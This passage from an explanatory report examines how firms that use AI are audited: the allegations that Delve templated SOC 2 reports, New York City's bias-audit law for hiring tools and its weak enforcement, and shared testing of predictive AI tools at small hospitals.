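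This is an eighth of the $48,000 that the recruitment firm would pay each year for the hypothetical part-time officer, but it buys only an audit. It might also be more than an audit costs on the open market. If other sellers charge $3,000, some may be more efficient, and others may be skipping most of the testing. Plants in Gujarat typically paid less than a proper audit cost, and many received false reports.

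A flat fee would burden small firms most. If the fee were $6,000, a firm of 30 people would pay $200 per employee, and a company of 3,000 would pay $2. The pool could charge by headcount or by the number of applicants the tool ranks, though large companies would object if they had to pay far more than their own audits cost.

The pool could also audit a random third of firms each year and split the cost among all of them. Each firm would pay about $2,000 a year, and none would know in advance when it would be audited. But a firm could go several years without an audit, and the vendor might change the ranking tool many times in that period.

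## Delve and compliance certificates sold to start-ups

Software start-ups choose and pay their own auditors. Many want a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. In March 2026 an anonymous client accused Delve, which helps start-ups get these reports, of writing the auditors' conclusions before any audit took place. Delve denies this, and there appears to be no official finding either way.

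### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the standards for System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report provides as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. She stresses that it is not a certification and that two companies' reports can cover quite different things. An auditor may examine security alone or add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles data correctly).

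If a software company states that it closes a departing employee's accounts within a day, the auditor might pick 20 former employees from the payroll and check when each one's accounts were closed. A Type I report covers only whether such a control is well designed on a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether it worked over a period of months.

The company writes the description of its system and, often with an adviser's help, the list of controls. The auditor must design the tests, record the results and write the overall opinion, and anyone else who writes those parts is doing the auditor's job.

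Customers use the reports to check suppliers they cannot inspect. According to KPMG's *Beyond compliance*, some use them to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier. No law requires a start-up to have a SOC 2 report, but a large company may refuse to send its data to a little-known AI firm that lacks one. The recruitment firm might ask for one from the company that built its ranking tool, since that company may hold thousands of applicants' CVs. But a clean report would not show that the rankings are fair, because a tool can keep CVs secure and still mark down older women.

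### Who pays whom

Start-ups often go first to an automation platform such as Delve, which sells software for collecting compliance evidence and may introduce them to an auditor. The start-up pays the platform, and either pays the auditor separately or buys a package that includes the audit. It then gives the audit report to prospective customers, who pay nothing for it.

An auditor in this chain depends on the platform as well as the client. If a platform supplies half of an auditor's work, the auditor could lose far more than one client's fee by becoming known for failing the platform's customers in audits. The AICPA's ethics guidance, summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, identifies heavy reliance on one platform's referrals as a threat to independence. It also warns about platforms that set the auditor's deadline or fee.

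The client who made the allegations, writing as DeepDelver (2026), says in *Delve* that the company cut its price for a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client's firm threatened to go elsewhere. Delve also reportedly added a certificate for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the client's firm got only an automated scan.

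DeepDelver also reported that a director of an audit firm that Delve used had quoted less than $2,000 for a SOC 2 audit and an ISO 27001 audit together. DeepDelver did not publish the messages. At $250 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for an AI officer, $2,000 would pay for eight hours of work across both audits.

### The allegations

In December 2025 a few hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email with a link to a Delve spreadsheet that anyone could open. The spreadsheet linked to clients' draft audit reports. DeepDelver, whose employer received the email, analysed the files with people from other client firms.

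The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them included the same sentence about security software. Firms that use the same template will share sentences, so the auditors' results are more important evidence than this repetition.

According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports contained the same tests and conclusions. In every report, four controls were marked as untestable because the relevant event had supposedly never happened. According to the reports, no client had reported a security incident, changed its key staff significantly or lost a customer. The fourth control was cybersecurity insurance, which supposedly could not be tested because there had been no cyber incident, although a company can show its policy at any time. All 259 reports also contained the same grammatical error, "because there no security incidents reported".

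It is very unlikely that none of these clients lost a customer. Even if each had a 99% chance of keeping every customer during its audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At 95% each, it would be about one in 590,000.

Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the client had supplied a description of its company. DeepDelver also found auditor's reports in drafts generated from meaningless test entries such as "sdf".

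The post also accused Delve of supplying false evidence. According to the post, Delve's platform offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, a standard list of ten risks and three invented security incidents for a simulation exercise. DeepDelver says that when the firm forgot to enrol some employees before the audit period, Delve marked their training, background checks and device security as complete.

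According to DeepDelver, two firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. The leak cannot confirm that figure, because the spreadsheet was called "Ongoing Accorp audits", so most of the SOC 2 reports in it would be Accorp's. Also, the 494 reports could cover at most 29% of the more than 1,700 customers Delve later claimed.

DeepDelver's firm was also partly at fault. It adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a customer's security questions. These admissions make the account somewhat more believable because they reflect badly on the author.

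### Delve's answers

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues or fakes audit reports. Delve acknowledges giving customers draft reports, but says that independent auditors then test the controls and issue the final versions.

| Allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports and opinions |
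| The reports came from one template | Auditors supply the templates, and standard sets of controls lead to similar wording |
| Delve supplied false minutes and other evidence | These were starting points for customers to review and change |
| Delve relied on auditors who approved anything | Customers can choose their own auditor, and other platforms use the same audit firms |

Templates could explain why the reports describe the same controls, and perhaps why auditors tested them in the same way, but not why every client had the same results. DeepDelver compared drafts with published reports and found no change to the text except a digital signature, which suggests that auditors had not replaced any placeholder results. This comparison is the strongest evidence against Delve's explanation, though it covers only a few clients. Working papers would show whether the auditors did any tests of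 their own.

Templates also do not explain completed training records for employees who had done no training. Delve denies producing any fake evidence, but its published answer does not specifically address this allegation.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, was more apologetic in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, where he wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, had stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and was offering active customers free new audits and penetration tests. These steps suggest that Delve saw problems with its audits, but Kaushik did not admit that any report was false.

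Kaushik blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, and said the posts included fabricated claims. In December he had told clients that human error had made the spreadsheet public. Delve has confirmed that the spreadsheet was its own, so the leaked reports, unlike the account of the sales call, do not depend on DeepDelver's honesty.

### Investors, inquiries and clients

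Delve raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. After the allegations, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped the company (The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, 2026). Insight Partners, which had led the July investment, appears to have deleted posts about it but later restored the main one (TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*). Investors may distance themselves from a company to protect their own reputations, so their actions are weak evidence about the reports.

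The AICPA has confirmed a professional inquiry. Its notice refers to anonymous allegations about "a compliance vendor" that offers SOC services, but does not name Delve. The AICPA promises to act against members who broke professional standards and to help regulators deal with unlicensed firms. There appears to be no confirmed criminal inquiry.

The clearest example of litigation is a class action that Lisa Gill brought on 1 April 2026 against Mercor, a supplier of data to AI developers that is said to be a Delve client, alleging that it lacked basic cybersecurity protections before a data breach. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, blames Mercor's reliance on Delve, but the lawsuit does not establish that link. Even if Mercor's audit was worthless, a proper one might not have found the weakness the attackers used.

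Clients with doubtful reports have to work out which of their promises to customers are still true. In *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS recommended that they compare the report with their actual practices and get the auditor's written confirmation that it designed and ran its own tests. They should also withdraw or narrow any security claims they cannot support. Kaushik said a significant number of clients had accepted new audits, but there appear to be no published results. A new audit also cannot undo a contract the client won with the old report.

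### Why so few people read the reports

The start-up, the platform and the auditor each gain little in the short term from finding a fault. The start-up mainly wants the report to satisfy a customer, and reading it carefully might reveal a problem that delays the sale. The platform's selling point is speed, and the auditor earns more per hour by approving a report quickly.

The buyer has the most to lose from a false report, but its employees may not have time to read it. If a company has 150 software suppliers and a careful review of each takes four hours, reviewing them all every year would take 600 hours, a third of a full-time employee's time. The manager who wants the new software also gains nothing from a delay. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never looked at the firm's report, while others asked for the evidence behind it. The firm lost several deals during those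 checks, so at least some buyers did scrutinize their suppliers.

One report in the leak contained an error that a careful buyer could have found from that report alone. A subsidiary of a listed company stated that its audit covered all five areas, but DeepDelver found that the tests covered only security. But most of the alleged faults could be seen only by comparing many clients' reports, as with the cluster of pollution readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat. SOC 2 reports are confidential and meant for a limited group of readers, so a buyer would rarely see another client's copy. Delve and its auditors were best placed to notice the similarities but had little incentive to report them.

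A small buyer such as the recruitment firm can still confirm the auditor's licence, look for results that do not fit the control, and ask for one underlying document, such as the penetration test report. These checks might take an hour and would be worth doing for any vendor that holds applicants' data.

### When one provider serves hundreds of firms

A shared provider can make the same mistake at every client, a problem known as correlated failure. Suppose 500 start-ups each hire a different auditor, and each auditor has an independent 2% chance of producing a worthless report. About ten reports will be worthless, and the number will almost never exceed 20. If all 500 use one provider with the same 2% chance of failure, the average is still ten, but there is a 98% chance that every report is sound and a 2% chance that all 500 are worthless.

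This matters particularly to a buyer whose suppliers use the same provider. If ten suppliers use ten unrelated auditors, the buyer can expect most of the reports to be sound. If all ten reports come through one provider, the buyer may think it has ten independent checks when it has only one.

Sharing also makes faults easier to correct. DeepDelver noticed that Delve added a missing "The" to its template in early August 2025, and the correction then appeared in all new reports. A provider could fix a serious error just as quickly. One leak also exposed hundreds of reports, whereas 500 careless auditors working separately might have escaped notice for years. For the same reasons, a part-time AI officer who gives ten clients the same test should have someone else check it before the first client uses it.

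### How the accounting profession responded

Accountants had warned about copied reports before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, on suppliers whose reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with cheaper auditors, so O'Brien had an interest in criticising them. Platforms argue that they make audits more accessible and efficient, and experts in the article agree that software can spare clients from sending dozens of screenshots.

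The AICPA then tightened peer review, in which accountants check the quality of another accounting firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert warning reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough. Reviewers who see signs of elevated risk may now compare several audits, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor its work to each client, the audits do not meet professional standards. The firm may have to change its procedures or have an outsider review completed audits.

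Comparing five reports should easily expose a firm that copies all its reports, but it works less well if the firm copies only some. If one report in five is a copy, a random sample of five will include at least two copies only about 26% of the time. Reviewers would do better to run a text comparison on all the firm's reports, as DeepDelver did with the leaked files.

Peer review also has gaps. A new firm can sell audits before its first review, according to *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a blog post by the vendor Lema AI. Peer review does not cover people without a licence, though Pawlicki says they break state law if they sign reports as if they were CPAs.

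In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria for SOC 2 audits. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft would combine overlapping criteria and add points about AI for auditors to consider, including how a company monitors its models, manages training data and handles the risks of automated decisions. The consultation closes on 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed.

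These changes could make a ranking vendor's report more useful to the recruitment firm, for example by showing whether the vendor monitors its model after an update. But they concern what auditors examine, and would not stop an auditor from copying results without examining anything, which is the main allegation against Delve's auditors. A second consultation, announced in November, covers how companies describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026)). Better descriptions would help buyers notice boilerplate, but would not show that anyone had tested the controls.

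### The new certification for AI systems

Also in October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a certification for AI systems and agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). AIUC-1 covers safety and reliability as well as security and privacy, so a buyer should learn more about an AI product from the combined review than from SOC 2 alone.

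The AI vendor would presumably pay for the certification, as software companies do for a SOC 2 report. If the vendor also chooses the auditor, the certification will have the same conflict of interest as a SOC 2 report. AIUC could reduce the conflict by repeating a random sample of the tests itself, or by assigning auditors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Insurance could also help, because AIUC would have a financial reason to read the reports and reject weak ones if it had to pay claims when a certified system caused losses. That incentive would be much weaker if other insurers bore the losses or if the policies excluded the most likely failures. A policy might exclude discrimination by a ranking tool, for example, so the recruitment firm should check both the certificate's scope and the insurance policy.

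The certification covers the vendor's product, so someone would still have to watch how the recruitment firm's own staff use the tool.

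## Outside bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City requires employers to get an outside audit of certain hiring tools, whereas no law requires a software start-up to buy a SOC 2 report. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to Wright and colleagues (2024) in *Null Compliance*. The duty falls on the deployer, not the vendor that built the tool. A 30-person recruitment firm that opened an office in the city could therefore need an independent auditor every year, which Colorado's new act would not require.

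### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

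The law almost certainly applies if the firm's recruiters open only the ten CVs that the tool ranks highest, but probably does not if they read every CV and give the rank no more weight than several other factors. Two firms can therefore use the same product while only one needs an audit, and each firm decides for itself whether it needs one.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), applies the rules to jobs based at least partly at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. It mentions no exemption for small firms. Screening counts as an employment decision, but searching a bank of old CVs for people to approach does not, because those people have not applied for a specific job. Much of a recruiter's work may therefore fall outside the law.

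A firm that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year.
- The firm must publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the results for each group. It must also say how many applicants belonged to an unknown group.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses, at least ten business days before using it.

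The notice must explain how to ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as one for a disability. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer has to offer another process only where some other law requires one, although DLA Piper calls this a right to "opt out".

Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The minimum is $375 according to Gibson Dunn (2023) but $500 according to Wright and colleagues. The law's text is also unclear on whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. A single violation fined at the top rate every day for a year would cost $547,500, enough to close many small firms.

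Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, or if they have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also cannot have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company. These rules exclude a consultant who sold the firm its ranking tool. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the rules do little to prevent consultant capture. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

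### How to calculate the impact ratio

The auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, different races or ethnicities, and combinations of the two. Suppose a tool shortlists applicants from two groups as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 80 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so group B's is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to shortlist 32 people from group B.

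Local Law 144 does not use the four-fifths rule or set any other pass mark. The firm could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. But other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure as evidence in a lawsuit.

The ratio also does not show whether the applicants in the two groups were equally qualified, whether the tool picked the right people from each, or whether the numbers are too small to mean much. The required comparison does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An audit could therefore miss the ranking tool that marks down older women, because it would compare women of all ages with men.

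For tools that score applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. This measure can miss a disparity at a firm whose recruiters look only at the top of the list. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if recruiters open only the top ten CVs, and nine of those are from group A, they are a ninth as likely to open the CV of an applicant from group B.

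Missing information can matter even more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If the table above left out 20 people of unknown race, and all 20 belonged to group B, that group's ratio could range from 0.58, with none of them shortlisted, to 1.00, with all of them shortlisted.

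Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the published audits that gave the number of applicants whose backgrounds were unknown. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. That case is unlikely, since those applicants would all have to belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.80.

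### Audits that use other employers' data

A small employer rarely has enough applicants for a meaningful audit, so the city lets it rely on data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different jobs. The vendor can hire the independent auditor and collect the data. The employer may then publish the result as its own audit if it contributed its data or is using the tool for the first time.

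This makes complying with the law affordable for a 30-person firm, and a pooled audit tests the tool itself better than an audit of 20 applicants. But it shows almost nothing about how the firm uses the tool. Suppose a pooled audit covers 2,000 applicants from group B, of whom 20 applied through the recruitment firm. The other employers shortlisted 720 of their 1,980, and group A's shortlisting rate was 40%. The pooled ratio of group B's rate to group A's would be 0.91 if the recruitment firm shortlisted eight of its 20 applicants, and 0.90 if it shortlisted none.

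Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its published audit. They also found that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share the same underlying analysis. The pooling rule may make this lawful, but a candidate who reads JetBlue's report would expect it to be about JetBlue.

A firm can fix most of this by asking the auditor to report the firm's figures next to the pooled ones. With 20 applicants, one year's figures would prove little, but zero out of 20 would be a good reason to look at what the recruiters were doing.

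An auditor with too little real data may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied did this. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which does not test the tool. Among audits of real applicants, 54% contained at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. This usually happened because the auditor had compared groups with something other than the highest rate.

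### What 155 students could find

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They looked at each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages but did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

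Only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit, and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Eleven employers had published both.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have relied on it too little for the law to apply. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, had an audit and decided not to publish it, or posted the report where a student could not find it in half an hour. Some may never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

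The compliance rate depends heavily on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. The 18 audits would mean that nearly all covered employers complied if 5% of the 391 used such a tool, but only about one in eleven if half did. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city. That may protect applicants from a biased tool, but it does not show that the employer's human recruiters are fairer.

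The audits that did appear reported mostly favorable results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80, which is compatible with the earlier result. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, about half the reports would include at least one.

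Employers with bad results also have a reason to keep them private. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the city might never notice a missing audit. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

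The study is weaker evidence about small firms. Most employers in its sample had hired Cornell graduates or offered well-known internships, and the researchers found no audits from employment agencies, which would include the recruitment firm.

### The auditors' own accounts

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well as a system of auditing. Several had met clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below the four-fifths threshold.

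The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Some also sold advice on preparing for the audit or fixing the problems it found, and two said this work paid better than the audit. Others thought an auditor should give no advice, and two contrasted New York's rule with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. New York's rule is much looser. It excludes auditors who helped use or develop the tool, but advising a client on its data does not clearly count as either.

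A few employers had another department of their own company do the audit. The city's guidance rules this out because auditors who work for the employer are not independent.

Many auditors found it harder to get the data than to do the calculation. The vendor often holds the records, but the law puts no duty on it, and it may refuse to share them or require confidentiality agreements. One auditor described being "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. A firm of 30 people has less leverage over a large vendor, so it should get the vendor to agree to the auditor's access before it signs the contract for the tool.

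The same auditor said the city gave so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids it, and one client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men.

The auditors who gave these accounts have a financial interest in the subject, since clearer rules and stricter enforcement would bring them more business. Not all the auditors the researchers approached agreed to take part. But several interviewees described practices that reflect badly on their own profession, which makes the accounts more credible. Interviewees also reported some benefits. One said the audits had got clients' staff, including people who had not previously felt entitled to an opinion, talking about how their company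 should use AI.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of these may not be breaches, but even if only half were, DCWP would have missed most of them.

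A lack of staff does not obviously explain the difference. One person spending a full day on each of the 32 companies would have needed less than seven weeks over two years. The Comptroller found that reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. More careful reading would probably have caught many of the problems with little extra work.

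The department relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, and this method was also failing. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Few applicants would call at all, because those who received no notice may not know that an employer used a tool. The guidance nonetheless asks anyone who complains to give the tool's name and type.

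A firm that considers only the money has little reason to comply under these conditions. Suppose an audit costs $5,000 and the firm expects a fine of $30,000, or 20 days at the top daily rate, if the city catches it without one. Skipping the audit is cheaper unless the annual chance of being caught is higher than one in six. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. Many firms will comply anyway because they want to obey the law or their large clients insist, but those firms were probably already careful.

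New York's arrangement is a weak form of regulatory reliance. Under the US bank regulators' 2003 policy, examiners are to judge the quality of an internal audit before relying on it. New York's department relied on auditors it had not approved, who worked with data supplied by employers and vendors, and it missed faults that other readers could see in the published summaries. Reading the summaries would not be enough to catch an auditor who had picked favourable rows from the applicant log. Someone would have to repeat the calculation from the full log at a sample of firms, much as engineers in Gujarat returned to measure the same chimneys.

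Publishing the audits did make some checking possible. Gerchick and colleagues compared 116 of them, and the Comptroller compared the city's conclusions with its own. Nobody outside Delve could easily check its SOC 2 reports in this way until hundreds of them leaked. But Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for the New York audits, and found that some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers be required to send every audit to the department for a public register, which would make checking far easier.

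### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could be the most useful change, because they might show whether recruiters really treat a ranking as one factor among many.

The department has also become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more funding and staff under Sam Levine, a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and tells companies to expect tougher enforcement. It is unclear how much of this effort has gone into Local Law 144. In August 2026, two employment lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), still cited the Comptroller's finding of "significant enforcement gaps" as a main development in the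 field. Predictions of a crackdown also tend to come from firms that sell help with compliance. One example is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. If the study covers only current employees, it will miss applicants whom a ranking tool screened out.

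## Shared AI oversight for small hospitals and clinics

New York lets an employer rely on a bias audit based mostly on data about other employers' applicants. A hospital takes a similar risk when it relies on tests done at other hospitals, and the stakes are higher because many hospitals use AI to predict which patients will become dangerously ill. Small hospitals and clinics have started to share expertise for checking these tools, and their experience is some of the most direct evidence on shared help for firms that use AI.

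### Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

A hospital that buys a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may see only the developer's results from other hospitals. To test the tool locally, staff can run it on their own patients without showing doctors the alerts, and compare its predictions with what happened. They count missed cases and false alerts, then repeat the count for different groups of patients to check for bias.

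Suppose a tool flags 80% of patients who go on to develop sepsis and 10% of those who don't. Its developer tested it at a teaching hospital where 100 in every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. At a small hospital, only 20 in every 1,000 do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Teaching hospital | Small hospital, same error rates | Small hospital, late blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 80 | 16 | 10 |
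| Sepsis cases missed | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% | 9% |

In the middle column, the tool works as well as before, but six out of seven alerts are false, and nurses may stop responding to them. In the last column, the small hospital sends blood samples to an outside laboratory, and the results often arrive too late for the tool to use, so it misses half the cases. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that sepsis alerts have worked in one setting and been ineffective in another.

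A small hospital will struggle to measure precisely how often an AI tool catches sepsis, because it has few cases. If it has 20 cases in a year and the tool catches 16, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their records could narrow the range to between 74% and 85%, but the average might hide worse results at one hospital with late blood tests. Checking for bias is harder still, because each patient group has even fewer cases.

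A tool's performance can also drift, or change after installation, for example if the hospital opens a cancer ward or changes laboratories, or if the vendor updates the model. A sudden jump in alerts is a useful early sign because staff can notice it before they know how the patients fared. Accuracy is harder to track once doctors see the alerts, because a correct alert will look false if they treat the patient early and prevent serious illness.

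Somebody must also decide when to switch the tool off. The hospital could agree in advance to review it if, say, fewer than one alert in ten is correct, and name the person who can suspend it. The small hospital with late blood tests would have to hold that review, but switching the tool off would lose ten correct warnings. Whether that matters depends on how many of the ten patients the nurses would have spotted anyway, and only someone who knows the ward can judge that.

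### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published one of the first national studies of how hospitals use and test predictive models in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They analysed answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models, according to the university's summary, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025). Of those hospitals, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. Gulamali and colleagues explain that the 61% and 44% count hospitals that tested most or all of their tools.

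Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive AI models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger health systems, or built their own tools (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). Nong warned that poorer and rural hospitals often buy tools "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients. These hospitals therefore have the most need for local testing, even though they are the least able to do it.

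Testing had become more common by 2024, but the gap between independent hospitals and members of larger systems had widened. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those hospitals, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias.

| Tested or monitored all or most models, 2024 | Independent hospitals | Members of a larger system |
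|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 31% | 62% |
| Monitoring after installation | 38% | 62% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals that belonged to a system. Among independent hospitals it went from 44% to 41%, a change small enough to be chance. Size mattered much less, with 65% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds testing for accuracy, compared with 74% of those with more than 400. A small hospital with a large parent therefore seems much better placed than a small independent one.

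However, the survey asked whether anyone had tested the models on data from "your hospital or health system". A 40-bed hospital could truthfully answer yes if its parent system had tested the sepsis tool only at a teaching hospital 100 miles away, so some of the gap may reflect testing done at other hospitals. Also, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

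*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used some form of AI and 69% used predictive AI. It does not cover local testing. AI scribes, which turn recordings of appointments into medical notes, had become the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. Testing a scribe takes different work, since someone has to compare a sample of its notes with what the doctor and patient said.

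### Coaching for community clinics

Small providers rarely employ anyone who can run these tests. Mark Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation told Healthcare Dive that hiring a data scientist probably makes no sense for some of them, because the salary is high and the work brings in no revenue from patients.

Sendak co-leads the Health AI Partnership, a collaboration based at Duke University. In 2024 it launched a support programme, the Practice Network. The partnership chose five organisations: four federally funded community health centres in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota, and a community hospital in North Carolina. Philanthropy pays for the programme. Each site picked its own project. Two chose AI scribes, two chose tools from the vendor of their patient-record system, and one chose a medical device approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

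During the 12-month programme, the sites received help from Duke's technical staff, monthly office hours with the Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper, and mentoring from the health system Kaiser Permanente. Gulamali and colleagues call this a hub-and-spoke model, in which expert "hubs" train and advise the sites, or "spokes". Each site stays responsible for its own conduct, as small US banks do when they pool compliance staff. Under the model, every site should have a team with a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a senior executive and a clinician who champions the tool. That team is responsible for the tool's safety, so the site presumably also decides whether to stop using it.

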